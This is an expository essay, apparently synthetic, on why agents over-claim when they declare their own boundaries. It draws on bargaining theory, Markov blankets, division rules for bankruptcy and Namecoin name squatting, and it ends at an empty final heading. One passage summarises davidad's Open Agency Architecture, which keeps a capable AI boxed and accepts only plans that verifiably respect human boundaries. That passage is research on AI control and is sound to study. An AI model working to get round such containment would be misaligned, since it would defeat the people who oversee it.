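# Over-claiming when agents declare their own boundaries

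## What it means for an agent to declare its own boundary

An agent's boundary is the line between what belongs to it and what does not. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state, an animal or a computer program. Its boundary may enclose its body and mind, the space it occupies, the resources it draws on and the information it keeps to itself. A court, a government or custom can set the boundary, or an observer can try to infer it from the physical facts. Under self-declaration, each agent instead states where its own boundary lies, and the others respect what it has stated.

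A statement of this kind is a claim. For things that come in amounts, such as land, water and computer memory, the claim is the amount the agent declares to be its own. Over-claiming means declaring more than it should. If others will respect whatever an agent declares, the agent has a reason to declare a lot. "More than it should" is harder to define, and the definition depends on what sort of thing a boundary is.

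### Boundaries and bargaining

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) that utility theory and game theory lack a concept they need, the boundary. Living systems require boundaries and work to maintain them, but the usual axioms for rational agents leave this out. He defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, the lasting separation of two social groups, and a national border. He excludes anything that is "just an arbitrary constraint or social norm". A boundary has to follow a real division in the world, so the living system's opinion alone cannot establish one.

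Critch wants to use the concept of a boundary in bargaining theory. The folk theorems of game theory show that a huge range of outcomes can be stable when players meet repeatedly or can make commitments. Bargaining theory adds axioms to pick one outcome from that range. The best-known solutions, one by John Nash and one by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, also need a disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the parties get if talks fail.

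A small example shows how much a party's fallback affects what it gets. Suppose two parties can share a gain of 12 and each values every unit equally. Nash's solution maximises the product of what the two get above their fallbacks, which here gives each party its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted. With fallbacks of 2 and 2, each ends up with 6. If the first party's secure fallback rises to 6, it ends up with 8 and the other with 4, so each extra unit of fallback raises its share by half a unit.

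The fallback can serve as the disagreement point only if it stays fixed during the negotiation, and Nash acknowledged in 1953 that it may not. In Critch's example, someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation. The other side may then go to the police instead of going home, so the threat has changed the payoffs of walking away. His remedy is a protected place to walk away to. For many people that place is their home, provided the neighbours keep to norms such as minding their own business. The boundary around the home fixes the disagreement point, so whoever draws that boundary influences every bargain that relies on it.

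To find out what fallback a party has, Critch would look for a strong physical membrane or, failing that, a social convention that protects one. If there were neither, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's membranes from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which party each would turn out to be. The last two tests are much less clear-cut than a physical boundary such as a cell wall, because people could have settled a convention differently and there is plenty of room to dispute the terms of a hypothetical agreement.

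### Finding the line without asking

If boundaries follow real divisions in the world, an outsider should be able to find them without relying on what anyone says. The usual tool for this is the Markov blanket, a concept from statistics. It is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside doesn't help you predict the inside any better. A cell membrane comes close, since most of what affects the cell's interior has to pass through it.

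Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) turns the notion into a definition. He divides the world into the environment (E), the system's interior (V) and a boundary with two parts: an active part (A), which the interior mainly controls and which carries its actions, and a passive part (P), which the environment mainly controls and which carries its perceptions. Leakage inward, or infiltration, is then the quantity

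I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where the primes mark the next moment in time. In words, it is the information that the environment gives about the system's next interior state and next action, over and above what the present interior and boundary already give. Exfiltration is the matching quantity for leakage outward. Both are zero for a perfect boundary. Real ones leak, so Critch calls a boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket.

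A measure of leakage can test a proposed boundary, but it need not single out one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person depending on the activity. For a learning program built on a neural network, what counts as the best policy can depend on whether the boundary is drawn around the whole network or only its last few layers. Abel and colleagues leave open how anyone should choose. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes nested boundaries, in which each cell has its own blanket inside the organism's larger one, and suggests that social groups may have blankets too.

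Theorists disagree about how much a Markov blanket shows about a system. *A Matter of Time* (2026) denies that having one is enough to make a system alive, autonomous or an agent. Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) argues that agent boundaries and Markov blankets don't match, though Demski later added that the argument made an unnecessary assumption about how blankets relate to causal models. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) reports that participants at a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries found they had each been making different assumptions about the basic terms.

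A commenter on Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) thinks that the boundaries drawn under different theories usually differ negligibly. That seems right for a human body, since few people are unsure where their skin is, but it is much less plausible for a share of a river.

### Where someone has to choose

The same contrast came up in a discussion of AI safety. David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, has proposed boundaries as a way to state what a powerful AI system must not do to people. His preferred aim, as Lakin's compilation records it, is to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considers far less ambitious than teaching a machine human values. Under his plan, the Open Agency Architecture, people would keep a highly capable system in a box and take from it only plans that verifiably leave the natural boundaries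 of humans intact. (He has since become technical adviser to the British programme he launched, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes as now concentrating on mathematical assurance tools and cybersecurity.)

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple says that he wants to formalise injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He also recognises that a boundary needs some protocol by which its owner can open it. Without one, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting into a patient who had consented to the operation.

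A comment on the dialogue raises a different objection. The commenter writes that one might expect a human body to have a single intuitive boundary, but that for property and the sovereignty of communities, several boundaries would work. Someone has to choose one by preference, the commenter argues, and the actual choices follow culture, law and custom and vary wildly. This does not refute Critch's claim, which concerns living systems and the layers they maintain, but it does limit how far the claim applies. Two of his own examples, the yard fence and the national border, separate an inside from an outside well enough once they are in place, but nothing in the causal structure of the world required the fence to be there rather than two metres to the left.

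Self-declaration is one way to make that choice, and it has merits. The agent usually knows more than anyone else about its own needs, such as how much water its crops take or which of its records would do damage if others obtained them. An outsider would have to investigate to learn this, and the investigation could itself cross the boundary. Asking the agent takes less effort and is less intrusive.

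Asking also respects the agent's autonomy. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch notes that respect for people's ability to decide for themselves is among the most strongly codified principles in research on human subjects. He cites the Belmont Report, the American statement of research ethics, as a model of how a powerful institution should treat people. Declaration also suits the surgeon's case, because only the patient's stated consent separates an operation from an assault. Critch gives a similar example of two paramecia, single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA. They cross each other's boundaries without violating them, as long as each one opens through its own decision process.

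Lakin favours protecting boundaries but is wary of letting agents declare their own. In the discussion beneath his *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), he grants that other agents' boundaries can be very hard to know, but adds that if you let them tell you, "you can get mugged too easily". Another commenter there imagines someone who declares that his membrane is his entire US state. If people could do that, everyone would have to pierce everyone else's membrane all the time, and the concept would become useless. A comment under *"Membranes" is better terminology than "boundaries" alone* (2023) gives a more extreme case, in which I draw my boundary to include you and then shoot anyone I dislike who tries to talk to you.

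### What makes a claim too large

Most readers see these examples as abuses, but explaining what is wrong with them takes some care. If a boundary is whatever its owner declares it to be, then the man who declares that his encloses a whole state is neither mistaken nor lying, just as parents cannot be mistaken about the name they give their child. Others may resent his claim or find that it conflicts with their own declarations, but they cannot call it false.

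An agent claims an amount C. Its warranted extent, W, is the amount it would get under the scheme's own standard if all the facts were known. The over-claim is C − W when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the declaration itself sets the standard, W equals C by definition and the over-claim is always zero. Over-claiming is therefore possible only when the standard is independent of the agent's declaration. The candidates for such a standard are need, actual use or control, and prior entitlement.

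A case from the discussion of Lakin's post shows how much a boundary based on causal separation can differ from one based on need. Someone asks whether destroying all your food sources without touching your body would pierce your membrane. Dalrymple answers that it almost certainly would not, because his boundaries concern a person's causal separation from their surroundings. He would protect food and clean water by separate rules. Lakin suggests that the case might count if boundaries extended to property rights, but the reply is that the food belongs to a farmer. If need determined the boundary, food would be among the first things inside it, because it keeps you alive.

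Basing a boundary on need matches the reason most people would give for respecting one, which is that the agent cannot live or do its work without what is inside. But outsiders can seldom observe need. The main argument for letting agents declare their own boundaries was that they know their needs better than outsiders do, and that same difference in knowledge makes it hard to catch an agent overstating its needs.

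Use and control are easier to see. Lakin's compilation describes a boundary in terms of what only the agent can observe, such as its experiences, and what only it can control, such as its actions. Critch's active boundary, the part that the interior mainly controls, is similar. A man who draws his boundary around his neighbour fails this standard, because he does not control the neighbour, who would fight back. But stronger agents tend to control more. In the dialogue with Dalrymple, Lakin remarks that a person whose brain you could scan in detail and simulate would no longer be sovereign from your perspective. And if use alone were the standard, a farmer who seized the next field and ploughed it would become entitled to claim it.

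Prior entitlement instead relies on what a law, a treaty or an earlier agreement has already granted. The commenter who raised the problem of property makes a similar proposal, that AI systems should match the boundaries the law now protects. This standard has a large practical advantage, because there are often records to consult. But it offers no guidance on a resource that nobody has held before, and it carries old injustices forward. Boundaries are also not always as clear in practice as on paper. In *The Boundaries of Property*, Blomley draws on research among gardeners in Vancouver to suggest that property boundaries can have complex and ambiguous meanings, which people work out between them and which do not always amount to "keep out".

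Of the three, need probably best explains why an over-claim does harm, since the harm is largely that one agent holds what another has more use for. The other two are easier to verify, so they may well serve as stand-ins for need in a working scheme.

### Two agents and 100 units

A numerical example makes the definitions concrete. Two agents, A and B, draw on a stock of 100 units, which could be water, land or computing time. A needs 60 units and B needs 30. A needed unit is worth 1 to its holder and any further unit is worth 0.2. An agent that needs n units and receives x of them therefore gets the value

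v(x) = min(x, n) + 0.2 × max(x − n, 0).

Each agent declares a claim of at most 100. The standard is need, so the warranted extents are 60 and 30. If both agents claim honestly, their claims total 90 and fit within the stock. Each agent's award, the amount it receives, then equals its claim, and the total value is 60 + 30 = 90. Ten units stay unassigned, but they would add only 2 to the total value if the agents took them. Moving a unit from an agent that needs it to one that does not reduces its value by four-fifths.

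If A claims 75 units, it over-claims by 15 relative to its need. If the scheme went by use and A had been using only 50 units, the over-claim would be 25. If the scheme went by entitlement and an old agreement had granted A 80 units, A would not be over-claiming.

Whether two claims conflict does not show whether they are honest. A could claim 70 units, which fits beside B's 30, and still over-claim by 10. If A really needed 80, two honest claims would total 110 and conflict. Each agent knows its own need, but whoever has to settle the claims sees only the two declared numbers and can tell from them only whether they fit.

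## Why claims grow when declaring them is free

When two claims do not fit, a division rule has to turn them into awards. The most familiar rule divides in proportion to the claims. Some other rules reward a large claim much less, but the proportional one shows the incentive most plainly. If A claims C_A, B claims C_B and the two together exceed the 100 units, then

A's award = 100 × C_A / (C_A + C_B)

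and B gets the rest. Agents whose claims do fit still get what they claimed.

A needs 60 units and B needs 30. Suppose B claims its 30 and A claims all 100. A then gets 76.9 units and B gets 23.1. A's 16.9 spare units are worth a total of 3.4 to A, while B is short 6.9 units that are worth 1 each to B.

If A claims 100, B can get exactly the 30 units it needs by claiming 42.9. This over-claim would do no harm, because A would keep 70 and the stock would yield its highest possible value. But each further unit is still worth 0.2 to B and a larger claim carries no penalty, so B's best reply is also to claim 100.

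| A's claim | B's claim | A's award | B's award | Value to A | Value to B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 100 | 30 | 76.9 | 23.1 | 63.4 | 23.1 | 86.5 |
| 100 | 42.9 | 70 | 30 | 62 | 30 | 92 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 84 |

When both claim 100, A is 10 units short and B holds 20 that it hardly needs. Total value has fallen from 90 to 84. B, which has the smaller need, is better off than under honest claims, while A is much worse off. A would gladly return to honest claims, but B would want compensation first.

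A cannot do better by restraining itself alone. If it returned to its honest claim of 60 while B claimed 100, it would get only 37.5 units. Under this rule, an agent's award rises with its own claim whatever the other agent does, so each should claim 100, the maximum allowed. Without that ceiling, either agent could always gain by claiming more.

### What a free claim can tell anyone

An administrator can't tell from two claims of 100 who needs what, so they might drop the formula and try to infer each agent's need from its statement, allowing for some exaggeration. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much such talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things. They found that the speaker in effect reveals only the range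 in which the truth lies, and reveals more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

For example, suppose B's need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The administrator wants to award what B needs, and B wants 10 units more than that. B cannot credibly state an exact figure, because it would add 10 to the true one. It can credibly say whether its need is below or above 30. The administrator then awards the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. If B needs exactly 30, it wants 40, which is 25 away from either award, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 15 if it needs less and 65 if it needs more, so it never gains by lying. If B always wanted 25 units more than it needed, it could not credibly say even whether its need was below or above a threshold.

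The problem is even worse in the running example, because extra units always have some value. An agent therefore prefers a larger award however little it needs. If some wording brought a larger award, every agent would use it.

Crawford and Sobel's listeners are fully rational, so speakers do not fool them on average. If everybody doubled their claims, listeners would simply halve them. To explain why language becomes inflated in practice, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add some listeners who believe what they hear. (A cost of lying can also produce inflation.) In their simplest case, the speaker cares about the average response of many listeners and wants it to be b higher than the truth, x. If a share α of the listeners is credulous, the speaker declares

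x + b/α.

Suppose an agent needs 30 but wants an average response of 40, and a quarter of its listeners are credulous. It declares 70. The credulous listeners respond with 70, and the others subtract the 40 of inflation they expect and respond with 30, so the average is 40. If only a tenth were credulous, the agent would have to declare 130. Inflation grows as credulous listeners become rarer, because the agent has to mislead each of them more to move the average by the same amount. The formula works only if claims can keep growing. If there is a ceiling, listeners can decode claims exactly only up to some level below it.

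Kartik and colleagues include no honest speakers, but their formula can be used to estimate how one would fare. Suppose listeners expect claims to be inflated by 40, and an agent truthfully declares a need of 60. Three-quarters of the listeners assume it needs 20 and respond with 20, while the rest respond with 60. The average response is 30, half of what the agent needs, so it would have to exaggerate for the average to match its need. Kartik and colleagues mention academic advisers who write overly positive letters of recommendation, and a frank letter is presumably discounted in the same way.

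*Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) allows for some honest speakers. The others exaggerate, which makes listeners sceptical, and a strategic listener may respond more moderately to a more aggressive claim. As honest speakers and naive listeners become very rare, only the highest messages remain in use, much as A and B both end at 100.

Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran a laboratory experiment in which two senders, each with private information about their own preferences, sent messages at the same time to one receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, their exaggeration grew over time, and communication broke down. Standard models of learning, or of reasoning a few steps ahead, only partly explained this. The match with A and B is loose, because the senders were trying to influence a single decision rather than claim shares of a stock. Still,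 the experiment suggests that claims may start out fairly informative and lose their meaning with repetition.

### Claiming what someone else needs

After an even split, A is still short of 10 units, which are worth 1 each to A and 0.2 each to B, so A could buy them from B. Lueck and Miceli (2004) explain the Coase theorem in *Property Law*. If property rights are well defined and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will trade their way to an efficient allocation whoever held the rights at the start, though the initial assignment still determines who ends up richer.

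Suppose A and B can pay each other and reach the Nash bargaining solution. If they fail to trade, A has a value of 50 and B has 34, so these are their disagreement points. Moving the 10 units creates a gain of 8, which they split equally. A therefore pays 6 and ends with 54, while B ends with 38, bringing total value back to 92.

So trade fixes the waste, but it also makes over-claiming more profitable. B would have had 30 from an honest claim and now has 38. It sold units for 0.6 each, three times what they were worth to B. An agent that can resell has reason to claim whatever others will need, including things it has no use for.

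The same holds for boundaries that nobody intends to sell. A wider boundary, if others recognise it, raises its owner's fallback, and in the earlier bargain over a gain of 12, a higher fallback brought one party more at the other's expense. If both sides raise their fallbacks from 2 to 5, they still end with 6 each, but each has to widen its boundary to avoid getting less when the other does so.

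### Binding oneself to a demand

So far, an agent could drop its claim if the other side resisted, but it may do better if it can't back down. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up the freedom to concede. For example, a negotiator who has publicly promised never to accept less than a certain amount would lose face by breaking that promise. If the other side believes this, it has to choose between meeting the demand and having no agreement.

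Suppose A binds itself in this way to a demand for 75 units, and the stock goes unused if there is no agreement. B needs 30 units but can get only 25 or nothing, so it takes the 25. If B had first bound itself to 50, A would have had to accept the other 50. If both bind themselves before either learns of the other's demand, the demands total 125, more than the 100 units available, and neither gets anything. A larger demand gets more when the other side yields, but is more likely to conflict with a demand the other side has already made.

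*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives a simple game that shows how much people can lose through such clashes. Two people may each claim an asset worth 99. If only one claims it, that person gets it. If both do, they fight and each loses 1. In two stable outcomes, one person claims and the other defers. In a third, neither has recognised priority and each claims with probability 0.99. They then fight about 98% of the time, and each can expect to gain nothing. The small loss from each fight does not help them, because it encourages them to claim more often.

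A person who can visibly commit to claiming escapes this outcome, since the other person then does better to defer. Myerson, following Schelling, explains how reputation can make the commitment believable. A state may react strongly to a tiny violation of its border because a weak reaction could lead others to expect it to give up much more. But a neighbour that places the border somewhere else will see the same reaction as an attack.

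Reputation also makes an over-claim hard to withdraw. Myerson's example is Melos, an Aegean island whose people asked Athens to spare them because they were Dorians, unlike the Ionians on other islands under Athenian rule. Athens could have kept a reputation for ruling only Ionian islands. But the Athenians feared that the other islands would take mercy as a sign that any island might break away. They sent a costly expedition and destroyed Melos, more to defend the breadth of their claim than for any value the island had to them.

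### The race to be first

If committing first is an advantage, claimants will hurry, especially where a scheme gives a resource to whoever claims it first. Lueck and Miceli describe a model of such a race. In it, a piece of land yields more each year as demand for it grows, and anyone can own it permanently by paying a one-off cost to establish a claim. Claiming early means paying this cost before the land yields enough to justify it.

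Suppose claiming a piece of land costs 1,000, the interest rate is 5%, and the land's annual yield grows by 3% a year. A single potential claimant would wait until the yield reached 50 a year, the yearly interest on the cost. The land would then be worth 2,500 (the yield divided by the gap between the two rates), so claiming it would bring a profit of 1,500.

With many identical rivals, nobody can wait for the best time to claim. Anyone who planned to claim at a yield of 50 would lose the land to someone who claimed at 49, and so on down to a yield of 20. At that point the land is worth 1,000, exactly what it costs to claim, so claiming any earlier would lose money. The winner claims about 30 years too soon, and the race uses up the entire profit.

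This result depends on the rivals being alike. If one person can establish a claim for 800 and everyone else needs 1,000, that person claims just ahead of the others and keeps a profit of about 200. If the rivals also know each other's costs, the others may see that they cannot win and stay out, and then there is no race.

Researchers disagree about how wasteful real races have been. Lueck and Miceli report that Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, criticised American homesteading, which gave public land to settlers who claimed it, for causing wasteful races. But Lueck and Miceli also cite studies of homesteading, mining and patents that found little waste.

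Later work on the Oklahoma land rushes, where thousands of people raced to stake out plots, supports part of the theory. In *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* (2020), Allen and Leonard used data on more than 73,000 homestead claims from five rushes and a lottery. They found that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier, as they would if the effort of winning a plot used up its value. But in *Why the Rush?* (2026), they argue that homesteading filled the frontier with settlers quickly enough to establish American sovereignty without military force. If so, settling the land early was not entirely wasteful, at least from the government's point of view.

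The model's outcome changes when making a claim takes almost no resources. Claiming ahead of rivals then stays profitable almost back to the start, so claimants take anything that might become valuable as soon as they are allowed to. They also take a lot, because a wide claim requires no more resources than a narrow one. They waste little on claiming itself. The damage comes later, when people who want to use a resource find that someone with no use for it already holds it.

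### Namecoin

Namecoin, a digital currency based on Bitcoin and launched in 2011, came close to this situation. Its public ledger also serves as a register of names, including internet addresses ending in .bit. Whoever registers an unclaimed name first controls it, and no authority asks why they want it. *An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design* (Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues, 2015) examined how people had used this freedom.

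Namecoin's designers set a fee of 50 coins for each new name at launch to stop people from grabbing all the desirable names at once. The fee halved about every two months until it disappeared. By the time of the study, registering a name took only a transaction fee of 0.005 coins at each step and a deposit of 0.01 coins. Holders also had to renew a name about every 250 days.

Kalodner and colleagues call a name squatted if its owner bought it hoping to sell and has almost no use for it compared with the person who would value it most. This is close to the need standard used for A and B. The researchers could not count each owner's names directly, because owners commonly keep each name under a separate pseudonymous address. But squatters wanted buyers to find them, so they tended to attach the same contact details to all their names. The 196,023 active names of all kinds had only 34,361 different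 entries. The researchers treated a name as squatted if its entry appeared about ten times or more, and estimated that squatters held at least 76% of the .bit names.

The researchers then looked for names in real use. Of 119,624 .bit names, 9,354 had settings that pointed to a location on the internet, and 5,374 of those returned a web page. Three squatters owned 4,629 of these. After removing the squatters' pages, duplicates, error pages and pages with almost no content, the researchers were left with 222 sites. Most of these were also available at an ordinary internet address, and only 28 had content that visitors could not reach without a .bit name.

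The figure of 28 is strict because it leaves out second addresses for existing sites, which a person may have good reason to want. The researchers also checked only each name's main page, over the standard unencrypted connection. But even 222 sites are fewer than two in every thousand names. It is unclear how much of this is due to squatting. Most people could not open a .bit address without special software or settings, so many names might have stood empty even without squatting, and Kalodner and colleagues accept that several factors could explain the low use.

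The choice of names is stronger evidence of over-claiming. People had registered every possible name of one or two characters and 59% of those with three, but only 1% of those with four. Squatters had also taken most of the names matching the world's most visited websites. They were claiming what others were likely to want, as B does when it can sell to A.

Very few of the squatted names seem to have found a buyer. Kalodner and colleagues searched the ledger for names that had passed from a squatter to an ordinary user and found about 250. They think this is probably an upper limit, although they could have missed private sales. Buyers couldn't search for names on offer below a given price and had to contact each holder separately, so the kind of trade that rescued A's 10 units did little here. They conclude that the fees were far too low to deter squatters.

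Bonneau (2015), a co-author of the study, reports in an email, *Namecoin, squatting and decentralized solutions to Zooko's triangle*, that Namecoin's official position was that squatting did not matter. He replies that four major squatters held more than 100,000 names. Kalodner and colleagues consider a respectable argument for Namecoin's position, that a squatter may act like a ticket broker, who buys at too low a price and resells to whoever values the ticket most. But a broker has to sell before the show, when the ticket loses its value, whereas the holder of a name can wait for demand to rise and turn away someone who would use it today. If enough holders do this, the demand may never come.

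OneName, a service that linked people's online accounts to a single identity, did better on the same ledger. It had roughly 20,000 names with distinct, well-formed entries, compared with about 1,000 for .bit. OneName paid its users' fees, so claims were free for them. Kalodner and colleagues suggest that squatting mattered less because these names were worth much less to anyone else, since people usually found a OneName profile through a link or a search and did not have to remember the name. OneName was also far easier to use, which may account for much of the difference.

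A later register, the Ethereum Name Service, attracted more lasting interest. In the first large-scale measurement of it, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that it had grown over its first four years. But growth in such a register doesn't necessarily mean that people are using more names, because names held for resale also count as registrations.

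## How overlapping claims are divided, and which rules reward the larger claim

Only one person can hold a name, but agents can share water or computing time. Under the proportional rule, claims of 100 from A and 30 from B became awards of 76.9 and 23.1. Other rules produce quite different awards from the same claims, and some give an agent much less reason to exaggerate.

Economists have mostly studied these rules as ways to divide a bankrupt firm's assets among creditors who are together owed more than the firm has. Thomson (2014) surveys this work in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*. In the formulas below, E is the stock, c_i is the claim of agent i, and C is the total of all claims. If C is no larger than E, every rule pays all claims in full.

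### Four division rules

Thomson traces the proportional rule to Aristotle. In this notation, each agent's award is c_i × E / C.

Constrained equal awards, which goes back to the medieval philosopher Maimonides, pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed:

award = min(c_i, α)

Here α is the cap at which the awards add up to E. With claims of 100 and 30, the cap is 70, so A gets 70 and B gets its full 30.

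Constrained equal losses, also from Maimonides, makes everyone give up the same amount, except that no award falls below zero:

award = max(c_i − β, 0)

The two claims exceed the stock by 30, so each agent gives up 15. A gets 85 and B gets 15.

The contested garment rule comes from a case in the Talmud. Two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The person who claims half has in effect conceded the other half, so only one half is in dispute. They split that half equally and end up with three-quarters and one-quarter. For two claimants i and j, the formula is

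award of i = (E + min(c_i, E) − min(c_j, E)) / 2

By claiming 30, B concedes 70 units to A, while A concedes nothing. They split the disputed 30 equally, which again gives A 85 and B 15. For two claimants, equal losses and contested garment always give the same division if neither can claim more than the whole stock. Without that limit, the results can differ sharply. If A claimed 200 and B claimed 100, equal losses would give A everything, while contested garment would cap each claim at the stock and give each claimant 50.

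The table shows what happens in the running example when one agent exaggerates and when both do. A's award comes first, then B's, with the total value to both agents in brackets.

| Rule | A claims 100, B claims 30 | A claims 60, B claims 100 | Both claim 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 76.9 and 23.1 (86.5) | 37.5 and 62.5 (74) | 50 and 50 (84) |
| Equal awards | 70 and 30 (92) | 50 and 50 (84) | 50 and 50 (84) |
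| Equal losses, contested garment | 85 and 15 (80) | 30 and 70 (68) | 50 and 50 (84) |

Equal awards does best when only A exaggerates. B's claim is less than half the stock, so A can't reduce B's award by claiming more. If only B exaggerates, A gets 50 under equal awards whether it is honest or claims 100. By being honest instead of claiming 100, A gets 12.5 units less under the proportional rule and 20 less under contested garment.

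Under equal awards, each of N claimants is guaranteed its full claim or an Nth of the stock, whichever is smaller. Thomson reports that for two claimants no other rule guarantees this. He also describes an experiment by Gächter and Riedl in which participants seemed to lean towards proportional division when claims were similar and towards equal awards when claims were further apart. The proportional rule is the most widely used in practice.

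### Why a larger claim never earns less

All four rules are claims monotonic, meaning that an agent never gets a smaller award by raising its claim if the other claims stay the same. Thomson notes that rules for dividing claims easily satisfy this requirement.

The four formulas reward a larger claim in different ways. Under the proportional rule, a larger claim is a larger fraction of the total claimed, so it receives a larger share. Under equal awards, each extra unit claimed earns a whole unit until the claim reaches the cap, and nothing after that. Under equal losses, an extra unit claimed raises the total shortfall by one, but the claimant bears only part of that increase because everyone who still receives something shares it. Under contested garment, the extra unit becomes disputed and the claimant receives half of it.

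If the claims are verified debts, monotonicity is hard to object to, because a creditor owed 80 should not get less than if the debt had been 70. But the formula takes only the claimed amounts as input, so it has to reward a larger lie just as it rewards a larger debt. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) calls this an inherent tension between fairness and incentives.

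Giving up monotonicity would not help much. A rule that cut awards for large claims would also hurt agents with large needs, and everyone else would claim whatever amount the rule rewarded most.

No division rule can stop A from also claiming the 10 units that honest claims leave unassigned, because the rules differ only when the claims add up to more than is available.

### What happens when claims are free

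Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012), in *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems*, studied claimants who choose their own claims and want as large an award as possible. Claims are free, and everyone faces the same upper limit on what they may claim. The division rule has to satisfy three conditions:

- It hands out the whole stock if the claims exceed it, and otherwise pays them in full.
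- It gives equal awards for equal claims.
- It never gives a smaller claim a larger award than a bigger one.

Under these conditions, every equilibrium in which the claimants don't randomise gives each of them an equal share of the stock, or the upper limit if that is smaller.

Suppose three agents share 90 units and one gets less than 30. It can raise its claim to the limit. No other agent can then have a larger claim, so none can get a larger award. If the claims use up the stock, the agent must now get at least 30. Any agent with less than an equal share can therefore gain by claiming more, so the claims settle only when every agent gets at least 30. Since the awards can't add up to more than 90, each agent then gets exactly 30.

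Ashlagi and colleagues also tried replacing the third condition with claims monotonicity. The result still holds for up to three claimants, but with four or more it can fail unless the rule is also nonbossy, meaning that no agent can change what others get without changing its own award.

All four rules satisfy the original conditions, so in the running example they all lead to 50 units per agent and a total value of 84. The administrator could have ignored the claims and divided by headcount, although that rewards anyone who can pose as two claimants. Under equal awards, only B has to exaggerate to reach this outcome, because A can declare its true need of 60 and still get 50. Ashlagi and colleagues conclude that if nobody can test whether claims are legitimate, the conflict will escalate as far as it can.

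This result depends on the common limit. If A could claim up to 100 and B only up to 50, both would still claim their maximum, but the proportional rule would give them 66.7 and 33.3, the contested garment rule would give 75 and 25, and equal awards would give 50 each. The proportional awards would cover both needs, but only because the limits happened to reflect those needs, and whoever set the limits would have had to know that B needs less than A.

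### Charging for both true and false claims

Legal systems usually require evidence for claims, investigate it and punish fraud. This makes lying expensive, but honest claimants also have to pay lawyers and collect documents, and they may claim less than they are owed if proof costs too much. Zumer and colleagues are the first to include both the cost of lying and the cost of proof in the bankruptcy problem.

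In their model, every claimant has a true entitlement and may claim anything up to the whole estate. The part of the claim up to the entitlement is true, and anything beyond it is false. A claimant pays t for each unit of the true part and f for each unit of the false part, with f at least as high as t, so that

net gain = award − t × (true part) − f × (false part)

Suppose an estate holds 100 in money, and one creditor is owed 70 and another 50. Under the contested garment rule, they receive 60 and 40 if both claim honestly. If the larger creditor claimed 71, that creditor would receive 60.5, and each further unit claimed would add another 0.5.

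Now suppose t is 0.3 and f is 0.6. The larger creditor does best by claiming the true amount, 70, which costs 21 to prove and leaves a net gain of 39. A claim of 100 would bring an award of 75, but it would cost 21 for the true part and 18 for the false part, leaving 36. A claim of 60 would save 3 in costs but reduce the award by 5, leaving 37.

An agent that claims one unit less than it is owed saves t but loses what that unit would have earned. If it claims one unit too many, it loses f but gains what the extra unit earns. In general, then, a rule makes honesty a best choice in every dispute exactly when t is no higher than the least an extra claimed unit can earn and f is no lower than the most it can earn. The proof covers rules whose awards change smoothly with the claims, apart from a limited number of kinks. Under the contested garment rule, an extra unit always earns 0.5, so honesty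 is a best choice in every dispute whenever t is at most 0.5 and f is at least 0.5.

The proportional rule does much worse on this test. An extra unit earns

E × (total of the other claims) / C²

Suppose one creditor is owed the whole estate of 100 and another is owed 1. The large creditor gains only about 0.01 by claiming the last unit, so if proof costs 0.02 per unit, it is better off not claiming that unit. For any positive cost of honest proof, there is some dispute in which a claimant would rather not prove everything. A creditor owed 2 who faces a claim of 99, by contrast, gains about 0.97 by claiming an extra unit. This gain can be arbitrarily close to 1 in other disputes, so f, the cost per unit of proving a false claim, must be at least 1. The proportional rule therefore guarantees honesty only if true claims cost nothing to prove and false ones cost at least as much as the claimant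 could gain from them.

The equal awards rule has the same requirements, because each unit claimed earns 1 up to the cap and nothing above it. Nobody would pay to prove the part of a debt above the cap. With three or more claimants, the equal losses rule also requires that true claims be free to prove, because it can leave a small claimant with nothing.

These are worst-case results, and the proportional rule can still keep creditors honest in a particular dispute. With debts of 70 and 50, claiming an extra unit earns the larger creditor about 0.35 and the smaller one about 0.49. Both would therefore claim honestly if each unit cost 0.3 to prove when true and 0.6 when false. But a court has to set these costs without knowing the true debts, and no positive cost of honest proof keeps creditors honest in every case.

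### The rule that tolerates the widest range of costs

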